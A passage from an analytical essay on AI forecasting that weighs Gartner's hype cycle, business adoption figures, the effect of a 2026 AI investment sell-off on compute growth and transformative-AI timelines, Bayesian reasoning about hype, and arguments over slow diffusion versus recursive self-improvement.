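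Gartner does change its ratings for other technologies. According to Analytics India Magazine, it moved autonomous vehicles from five to ten years in 2015 to more than ten in 2016, and by 2024 it had moved them back to five to ten. "Machine customers", software that buys things on someone's behalf, went from more than ten years on the 2024 chart to five to ten on the 2025 chart. Gartner can also expect a technology to reach the mainstream soon when few people use it yet. In 2024 it described both AGI and embodied AI, which trains a system together with the body or setting it will act in, as embryonic and used by less than 1 per cent of their target audience, but it put embodied AI only two to five years from the mainstream.

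The AGI rating also concerns adoption, so it is closer to an impact date than to a capability date, though people often quote it as if it established when AGI will exist. It is somewhat odd to give a hypothetical technology a market penetration, and Gartner even listed sample vendors, including Google and OpenAI.

Its 2024 profile of AGI does give reasons to expect a long wait for the capability itself. Pieter den Hamer, the analyst who wrote it, argued that deep learning is unreliable and limited at reasoning because it is based on probabilities, and that more data or computing power probably would not fix this, let alone produce AGI. He expected AGI to need other approaches, some not yet known. He also noted that scientists do not agree on what intelligence is, which makes any claim to have built AGI hard to check. He expected a backlash and possibly bans.

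The point about reasoning looks wrong now, at least for mathematics, where deep-learning systems have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Den Hamer could fairly reply that developers achieved this partly with new training methods and not just with more data, and that unreliability remains a problem. The lack of an agreed definition seems to me a reason to expect arguments about whether AGI has arrived, but only a weak reason to expect it late, since engineers built aeroplanes before anyone fully understood how birds fly. A backlash could delay AGI's spread for years after someone had built it.

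In 2025 Gartner moved AGI backwards on its emerging-technologies chart, as BigDATAwire noted. That same summer, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Did generative AI fall into the trough?

The first reports of a trough confused generative AI with cloud AI services, which let firms rent AI tools over the internet. In July 2024, THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that cloud AI services had dropped from the slope of enlightenment to the bottom of the trough in a year. Generative AI was only approaching the trough's edge. A few weeks later, Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reported that "AI" had hit rock bottom, but the Gartner comments it quoted were about cloud services.

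Even cloud AI services fell largely because the label came to cover different products. Gartner explained that it moved the dot back because so many new services based on generative AI had come onto the market. The older services, such as face recognition and speech transcription, had not become worse, but the category now included newer products with capacity problems and fluctuating prices.

In August, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was "over the Peak", and BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that it was on its way into the trough. Gartner placed it in the trough in 2025, and its analyst John-David Lovelock expected it to stay there until the end of 2026. In January, Gartner (2026) quoted him as saying that AI as a whole would be in the trough "throughout 2026".

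The best evidence for these claims comes from companies that had tried the technology. *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, Quagliotto's 2025 article for The Economist, cited figures from the data provider S&P Global showing that the share of companies that had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects had risen from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, admitted that it had gone too far in replacing customer-service staff and was rehiring people. Companies complained that their data sat in old, separate systems, that skilled staff were hard to find, and that one bad mistake by a chatbot could damage their brand.

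A trough involves more than failed trials, however. Linden and Fenn's guide gives several signs, and generative AI showed only some of them:

| Sign of a trough | Generative AI, 2024–26 |
|---|---|
| Early trials fail | Yes. Many companies abandoned most of their pilots |
| Press interest fades | No. In July 2026 Gartner was still remarking on the hype |
| Suppliers merge or fail | Some start-ups did, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025 |
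| Under 5 per cent of the target audience has adopted it | Nearly true of American businesses in early 2024, but not by 2026 |
| Investors can buy in cheaply | No. AI shares fell sharply only in autumn 2026 |

Spending rose steeply as well. TechRepublic's *Gartner* reports a forecast that worldwide generative AI spending would grow 76 per cent in 2025, to $644 billion. The January 2026 announcement in which Lovelock put AI in the trough also included a forecast that total AI spending would rise 44 per cent, to $2.5 trillion.

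Just over half of that increase was for infrastructure such as data centres, which technology companies were building in the hope of later demand. That spending isn't evidence that their customers were satisfied. But Gartner also forecast 60 per cent more spending on AI software, which is harder to explain if the buyers had lost interest. Lovelock's explanation was that firms had given up on their own ambitious projects and would mostly buy AI as part of software from their existing suppliers.

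Claims that AI had entered the trough of disillusionment were right about executives, who were disappointed. They were misleading about the technology and never a good guide to what ordinary users thought. Quagliotto reports that about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, twice as many as in February.

### Capability and use since 2025

AI improved more at mathematics during the supposed trough than during the whole boom before it. In July 2025 the best system scored about 5 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

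Results on unsolved problems are stronger evidence, because developers can't train a system on answers that nobody has. Djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in their papers. Thirty-two of them were solved within six months in 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On the strictest reading of "important", Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem came true about 58 years late.

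Results in mathematics may make AI look more capable than it is at other work. A computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on and lets users trust an answer without trusting the system that produced it. Few office jobs produce work that can be checked this way. According to Gartner's October 2026 article, companies' worries about generative AI have moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

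Adoption has grown much more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. The overall share was under 4 per cent in September 2023, though part of the rise came from the bureau widening its question. Adoption rose steadily, with no visible dip in 2024 or 2025, when it should have faltered if the disappointment had been widespread.

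Agents are at an earlier stage. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed them and that more than 60 per cent expected to within two years, the steepest planned adoption of any technology in the survey. Gartner usually runs that survey in the middle of the previous year, so the 17 per cent figure is probably from 2025 and the current figure is likely to be higher. Most of the agents did narrow jobs. Gartner (2026) also expects firms to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks.

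A company can also count as using AI when only a small part of it does. In another Gartner survey, only 22 per cent of organisations had spread AI across several business units or built their work around it. About 11 per cent of respondents didn't know what their department had spent on AI in 2025. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

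Between mid-2025 and late 2026, AI went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, while the share of companies that could see a difference in their profits did not change. Executives' expectations followed neither trend, falling for generative AI and rising for agents. In 2025 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people have found ways to use them for. The figures since then suggest that the overhang has grown. Large effects may follow once firms reorganise, as happened with electric motors, or the abilities that have improved fastest may not be the ones most firms need. The adoption figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

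### Is AI one technology or many?

Gartner has sometimes treated AI as many technologies and sometimes placed it on the hype cycle as a whole. iStart's *Tech hype cycle*, an article on the 2017 chart, notes that the chart's compilers called AI a class of technologies, not a single technology. In 2026 Gartner similarly described agents as "an ecosystem evolving at different speeds". But in 2020 one of its analysts said that AI "as a general concept" would be rolling off the peak, and Lovelock put all of AI in the trough for 2026. Gartner's 2026 publications could support almost any view of where AI stands. Gartner also put agents at the peak that year, and Hwang (2026), citing a report in The Register, says that it put generative AI applications, such as coding assistants, on the slope of enlightenment.

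The plateau has become hard to interpret too. Hwang reports that none of the 30 technologies on the 2026 generative AI chart had reached it, even though more than half of the target market had adopted *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that most AI products run on. That is well above Linden and Fenn's 30 per cent threshold, so either Gartner now requires more than adoption or its analysts are placing these technologies too early in the cycle. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicts that chatbots and other generative AI applications will reach the plateau "soon".

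Names cause some of the confusion. AI agents made their "debut" in 2025, but Linden and Fenn had already listed "intelligent agents" as a phoenix in 2003. The new agents are built on the same language models as generative AI, so Gartner had one use of the technology at the peak and another in the trough at the same time. If it had charted language models as a single entry, it might not have shown a crash.

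Successful parts of AI also tend to stop being classed as AI. In the 1990s, some machine-learning methods merged with statistics and became "data mining". In 2025, Gartner dropped computer vision from its AI chart because the technology had matured. If whatever works gets a new name or drops off the chart, AI will always seem to be still emerging, however much of it is in daily use.

Lighthill argued in 1973 that AI was not a single subject. He divided it into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and attempts to connect the two by building robots. He thought the first two were worthwhile and would be absorbed into engineering and biology, and he criticised the third most harshly. The division made sense for the systems of his time, since a program that proved theorems had little in common with one that recognised speech, and progress on one did not help the other.

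Separate curves make less sense for capability today. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents mostly run on the same few foundation models, so progress or a stall in model development affects all of them. Use is still divided in the way Lighthill described. A hospital, a bank and a software firm can buy the same model on the same day, but they have different regulators, different data and different consequences when the model makes a mistake. A single curve is therefore reasonable for what AI can do, with some allowance for robotics and other fields that lag behind, but forecasts of its use need a separate curve for each industry.

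## Would a fall in AI investment delay transformative AI?

A fall in AI share prices would probably not delay transformative AI much on its own, but a long fall in spending on chips and data centres would. If computing power stopped growing for three years, the delay could be from about one year to nearly three, depending mostly on how much algorithmic progress can make up for the missing chips. In autumn 2026 share prices fell sharply, but spending was still rising in the latest figures.

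### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October 2026. Its worst day since then was 5 November, after the Democrats won the US midterm elections and investors feared that new data centres would face more opposition. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value that day. Investors also worried about higher interest rates and doubted that companies would earn back what they were spending on AI. *Neoclouds*, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, did especially badly. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since the October record.

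AI shares fell again on 4 December. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, about an eighth below its record. That fall is still small compared with the 78 per cent the index lost after the dot-com bubble.

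### Share prices and spending

A company loses no money when investors sell its existing shares to one another at a lower price. It has to cut spending only if it needs to raise new money and can no longer do so cheaply. In the 1840s, British railway companies kept increasing their spending for two years after share prices peaked.

Large technology companies were still increasing their capital spending in October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and expected to spend more in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, forecast that spending by nine leading cloud companies would grow by 60 per cent in 2027.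 But both sets of figures predate the worst of the sell-off, and companies may have changed their plans since.

A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that shares could crash without investment falling much, since the largest cloud companies have steady income from other businesses. That argument is less reassuring than it was a year ago. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

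AI developers depend more heavily on investors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, the company can't sustain that growth for long without outside money.

### Borrowing and write-downs

Companies are borrowing more to pay for AI. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that uses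 the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both the sale and the investment.

Gartner (2026) estimated in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down lowers an asset's value in a company's accounts when the asset is worth less than recorded. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner calculated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, pay for financing and earn a 12 per cent return. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion.

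That is less than half of the $7.5 trillion that Gartner expects companies to invest from 2025 through 2030, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because equipment bought in 2030 would keep earning money for years. Even so, the shortfall is large enough that many owners would probably lose money.

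However, a chip works just as well after its owner has written down its value. Gartner's estimate assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, so by 2030 they would have built an enormous amount of computing power. Others could still use that computing power, as happened with optical fibre after 2001. A delay would come if companies saw the losses and cut their next round of orders.

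### How money affects dates

Money affects how soon AI capabilities arrive mainly by buying *compute*, the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has recently grown by 49 per cent a year. Together, these two rates multiply to roughly fivefold, so most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending.

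The other main source of progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Better training data also counts towards it. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from early 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

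Spending cuts take time to affect AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so companies that cancelled new projects in late 2026 would mostly lose capacity from late 2028 onwards. Reuters quotes a similar estimate from analysts at the bank UBS, who thought that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the capacity due to open in America in 2028.

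### How long would the delay be?

Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the two gains multiply. *Effective compute* then grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that transformative AI becomes possible at some fixed level of effective compute.

If compute stops growing for three years, developers miss a 64-fold increase (4 × 4 × 4). Once combined growth returns to twelvefold a year, making up that factor takes about 1.7 years, so they reach the threshold about 1.7 years late. If compute never grows again, progress comes only from better algorithms. At threefold a year, the progress that used to take one year takes about 2.3, so the remaining wait becomes about 2.3 times as long.

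In general, if compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, a halt of H years causes a delay of

H × ln(c) / (ln(c) + ln(a))

Epoch AI's fivefold growth in compute and a 3.5-fold improvement in algorithms give almost the same results as the original example. The speed of algorithmic progress makes more difference:

| Compute growth a year | Algorithmic improvement a year | Delay from a three-year halt | Remaining wait after a permanent halt |
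|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.7 years | 2.3 times as long |
| 5× | 3.5× | 1.7 years | 2.3 times as long |
| 5× | 2× | 2.1 years | 3.3 times as long |
| 5× | 10× | 1.2 years | 1.7 times as long |

In the second row, a three-year halt would move a threshold from five years away to 6.7, and a permanent halt would move it to 11.4. A nearer threshold would move less. Developers would reach one that was originally a year away in 2.3 years, before the three-year halt had ended.

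If developers spent the same amount every year, their compute would still grow by about 49 per cent annually because computing is getting cheaper. At the second row's rates, three years of flat spending would cause a delay of about 1.3 years. Compute would stop growing only if spending fell by about a third each year.

A smaller shock would delay transformative AI by only months. A comment on LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that a burst bubble might leave developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have in 2031. At the second row's rates, developers would make up that factor of three in about five months.

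### What if better algorithms also need compute?

The example treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, which is probably too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the case in which compute for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress.

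The model's measure of ability is *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, researchers need ever more experiments to keep up the same pace. The time horizon's growth rate then eventually becomes proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

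If the example worked this way, a three-year halt would delay a distant threshold by nearly three years. After a permanent halt, algorithms would still improve, but more slowly every year, so the remaining wait would not be a fixed multiple of what it would have been without the halt.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, assuming staff numbers kept growing at their recent rate. By the same arithmetic, a permanent halt in compute growth would slow it by about 90 per cent and make the remaining wait about ten times as long. But a company that had stopped buying chips would probably not keep hiring at that rate.

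They then applied the simpler version of the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which the company's compute starts growing more slowly around 2028. In this scenario, AI agents can complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

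The evidence for the model is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the historical trend can't separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew steadily. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, though they do not consider this test decisive. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their theory requires, but it levelled off slightly for the largest models. If the levelling-off is real, slower compute growth would cause even longer delays.

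Epoch AI's essay on algorithms contains evidence on both sides. Some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. In one comparison, the modern *transformer* design needed about a sixth as much compute as an older design in small training runs, but only a twenty-sixth as much in runs 30 times larger. Developers who stopped scaling up would therefore lose some of the apparent progress in algorithms. But according to the essay, AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data.

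The model also assumes there will be no *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next without needing many more chips. If one begins before a crash, a fall in investment might hardly delay AI. If it needs a little more compute than developers have when the crash comes, the delay could be much longer than in the illustrative example.

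Uncertainty about AI research may matter more than uncertainty about investment, because changing one assumption about research could move a forecast by 21 years, and few crashes would cause a delay that long. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed timeline model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the model's assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

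### What would soften or deepen a crash?

Chips that companies have already bought would soften the effect of a crash in AI investment. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so chips more than three years old make up only about 6 per cent of all the computing power sold. If companies stopped buying chips, they would therefore lose little of their computing power to ageing in the first three years, but nearly all of it after six.

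Short chip lives do more damage to the owners' finances. Gartner expects that most companies that rent out AI compute will not recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces the current one. It also predicts that over 80 per cent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. When a neocloud fails, a richer company can buy its chips cheaply, so the compute would still exist but fewer firms would own it.

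Long-term contracts would first soften a crash and then deepen it. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which would keep money flowing to suppliers for some time. But if a company's income falls, large commitments leave it less money for new projects. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments.

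Governments could replace some private money, but probably not most of it. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American AI companies might turn to defence contracts after a crash, and that China is well placed to endure one. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than a thousandth of what the four big technology companies invested in a single quarter of 2026. Public debt is also rising relative to GDP around the world, according to the Bank of England, so governments have less room to help than they used to.

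Chatham House also expects highly skilled people to lose their jobs in a crash, and AI perhaps to become too expensive to spread widely. Layoffs would slow research, especially if human expertise limits progress more than Whitfill and colleagues assume. Prices could rise if investors stopped subsidising some AI services, as they do now, but a glut of chips would make computing cheaper.

Businesses could also keep adopting existing AI while new models were delayed, because most have barely begun to use what today's systems can do. If capabilities stalled for a year or two, the impact date might then slip by less than the capability date. But if the crash caused a recession and firms cut their technology budgets, adoption would slow too.

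## What do these patterns imply for the date of transformative AI?

The hype cycle and Amara's law are a poor guide to when AI will be able to transform the economy, but a better guide to how long the change will take after that. Hype alone is no reason to expect a later date, and it may be weak evidence for an earlier one.

People draw three conclusions from the history. Some think transformative AI will arrive later than enthusiasts expect, because earlier booms disappointed. Some expect its effects to be enormous but to take decades. Others think the history hardly applies, because AI can speed up its own development.

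### Does past hype mean a later date?

Brooks has the longest public record of arguing for a later date. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to score them every New Year until 2050. In the eighth update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that AI and robotics were at "peak popular hype". He has seen many booms and crashes since he began working on machine learning in January 1976, and he called the current boom "the craziest".

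Brooks argues partly from base rates, since he thinks "extraordinary hype events" far outnumber extraordinary technologies. He also thinks people are wrong to expect businesses to adopt a technology as fast as researchers improve it, which may be every six months once it works in the laboratory. When a reader suggested in August 2026 that AI might need only ten years to become commonplace, Brooks replied that people had thought "this time is different" about all his earlier examples too.

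Greenstein, the economist who wrote the column on Amara's law, also reasons from earlier technologies, but he expects delay rather than failure. His AI examples suggest the delay can be short. OpenAI's models did not work well in 2019 and 2020, but the company kept revising them with test users and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dozens of firms now sell coding assistants and, according to Digitopoly, quickly copy any feature that a rival's users like. Friction is therefore a good reason to add some time to a technologist's forecast, but it doesn't determine how much.

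Brooks's predictions have held up well, and he thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, which some people found absurdly pessimistic. In 2025 the share was under 8.5 per cent.

Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", however, so like Gartner's "more than ten years" they can be wrong only if something happens early. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives the full list, which is mostly about machines that have to work in streets, homes or space. It has no date for AI writing software or proving theorems. The closest he came to predicting AGI was a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does, which he did not expect before 2050. He did predict that AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and it did, but he had no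 idea it would be language models.

One reply to Brooks is that some technologies spread unusually fast, and a base rate can't show in advance which ones will. Brooks himself missed one, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which launched 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and more than 530 times in the eight years after. A better reply is that hype can be evidence in a technology's favour even if it is wrong nearly every time.

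### What hype does to a probability

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. A forecaster compares how often the evidence would appear if a claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false.

Suppose a forecaster, before considering the hype, gives transformative AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. This starting estimate is called the *prior*. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 would then have transformative AI by 2035. Suppose there is heavy hype today in 90 per cent of those 300 worlds and in 45 per cent of the other 700.

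That makes 270 worlds with hype where AI arrives by 2035, and 315 with hype where it doesn't. Our world has hype, so it must be one of these 585. The chance that AI arrives by 2035 is therefore 270 out of 585, or 46 per cent. As a formula:

P(near | hype) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7) = 0.46

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that arrival is near given that there is hype. Other assumptions about hype give different answers from the same prior:

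| Hype where AI arrives by 2035 | Hype where it does not | Probability after seeing the hype |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 45% | 90% | 18% |

Hype lowers the probability that transformative AI is near only if hype is less common when arrival is near than when it is far off. If hype is equally common in both cases, observing it does not change the probability.

Brooks can be right about most hype even if hype is no reason for pessimism. Suppose ten in every thousand technologies transform the economy, and people hype nine of those ten and 198 of the other 990. About 96 per cent of hyped technologies then disappoint, but a hyped technology has a 4.3 per cent chance of transforming the economy, compared with 1 per cent for a technology picked at random.

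The figures for AI are hard to justify. One could use AI's own history to estimate how often hype occurs when arrival is *not* near. Transformative AI did not arrive in the ten years after any year from 1958 to 2016. If the booms ran from 1958 to 1973, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 onwards, 29 of those 59 years had hype, or 49 per cent. That is close to the 45 per cent in the example, but the 29 years come from only three booms.

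The answer also depends on what counts as hype. If hype means spending on the scale of 2026, none of those 59 years qualifies, and today's boom looks like much stronger evidence that transformative AI is near. But people can spend heavily even when the returns are decades away, as British railway investors did in the 1840s.

There is even less evidence for the 90 per cent figure, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. Sorescu and colleagues found share-price bubbles in 73 per cent of major innovations, but some bubbles come long before a technology's main effect. London's electric-light bubble was in 1882, about four decades before electricity's largest measured gains in American factories. A boom that early would count as an example of hype when arrival was not near.

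The hype cycle offers one reason why hype might be less common shortly before a technology arrives. Mainstream use comes after the peak of hype and the trough that follows, so a technology at its peak should still have some way to go. This counts against 2028 more than 2035, because Linden and Fenn thought a normal technology took only five to eight years to complete the cycle. This reasoning holds only if AI follows the cycle, which most technologies probably don't.

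Double counting is a more practical problem. People are excited about AI partly because of what it can do, so a forecaster who has already accounted for AI's test results shouldn't count the excitement they caused as separate evidence. Among worlds with the same test results, hype might occur in 95 per cent of those where transformative AI is near and 90 per cent of the rest. Seeing hype would then raise the forecaster's probability that it is near only from 30 to 31 per cent. For someone who follows AI closely, this small update is probably more accurate than a rise to 46 per cent.

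### Will the effects be large but slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI's likely importance to the Industrial Revolution's. But in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. So they expect transformative AI, and disagree with more excited forecasters largely about the impact date.

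In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and hasn't really started, even in software engineering, which adopted AI agents early.

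AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimated that writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing the product, fitting it into their systems and taking responsibility for it. Suppose a project used to take 30 days, ten of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 21 days, and even instant coding would only bring it down to 20.

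Another reason is reliability. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may handle the same 70 per cent of tasks correctly every time, so a firm can safely use it for those. Or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which makes it much harder to trust. Narayanan's team found that the benchmarks they examined did not distinguish between the two. In the models they tested, released over roughly two years, accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

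The argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down, because the delays come after a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They found it strange that some readers adopted their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They add that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either.

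This makes their view difficult to test. They say 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. A better test would be the share of working hours in which people use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If that share passed, say, 30 per cent by 2030, it would be hard to argue that AI was spreading at the usual speed.

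In the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Newman suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies made people reorganise the job around them. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory or train its workers, but a sufficiently capable AI system could read a firm's documents, connect itself to old software and teach the staff to use the AI. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

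That reply is convincing for delays that consist mostly of office work, but less so where somebody has to change a law or wait for a physical process. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. AI might propose better drugs and design better trials, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients fared.

### Could AI speed up its own arrival?

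Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60 per cent chance in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*. If it worked well, each generation of AI could develop the next one faster, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to future progress.

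Clark argues that AI doesn't need brilliant ideas to do this, because most AI research is patient engineering. Researchers make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat. In one of his examples, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

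AI did less well at the broader task of training small language models to do better on a set of tests. Models trained by the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions trained by human experts scored 51 per cent.

The strongest recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an AI "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

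Anthropic has made similar claims to investors. In a video promoting its share offering in November, it predicts that Claude will find ways to use computing power more efficiently "entirely by itself" (transcribed in Willison, 2026). It also reports that one of its models got Claude running on a new make of chip in three days with almost no human help. Similar work used to take dozens of engineers months. Anthropic was selling shares, so it had a strong incentive to choose its best example.

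These figures are an uncertain guide to the speed of research, because agents can run for hours without producing anything useful. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest. Its agents did very little high-level planning, and on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts. OpenAI also says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable.

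A researcher named Yang makes a more basic objection in Der Spiegel (2026), that self-improvement may stall after a single round if an AI system can't evaluate its own work. Narayanan similarly expects faster progress on things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, than on judgement or creativity.

Part of that objection is already out of date. In his keynote, Narayanan said language models were nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries, and Clark had conceded in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. AI has since helped solve many of the best-known open problems in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof, so these results don't show that AI can judge which research is worth doing when there is no quick test.

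Clark's forecast, even if right, is only about when AI will reach a capability. He expects slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials, to then limit the whole process. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts that it would suddenly put people out of work. Both could be right if AI research sped up enormously and hospitals, courts and factories did not. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

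### Why the patterns bear mainly on impact dates

The hype cycle ends with mainstream use, and Amara's law is about a technology's effects. The most useful historical evidence, from railways and electric motors, is also about what happened after those technologies worked.

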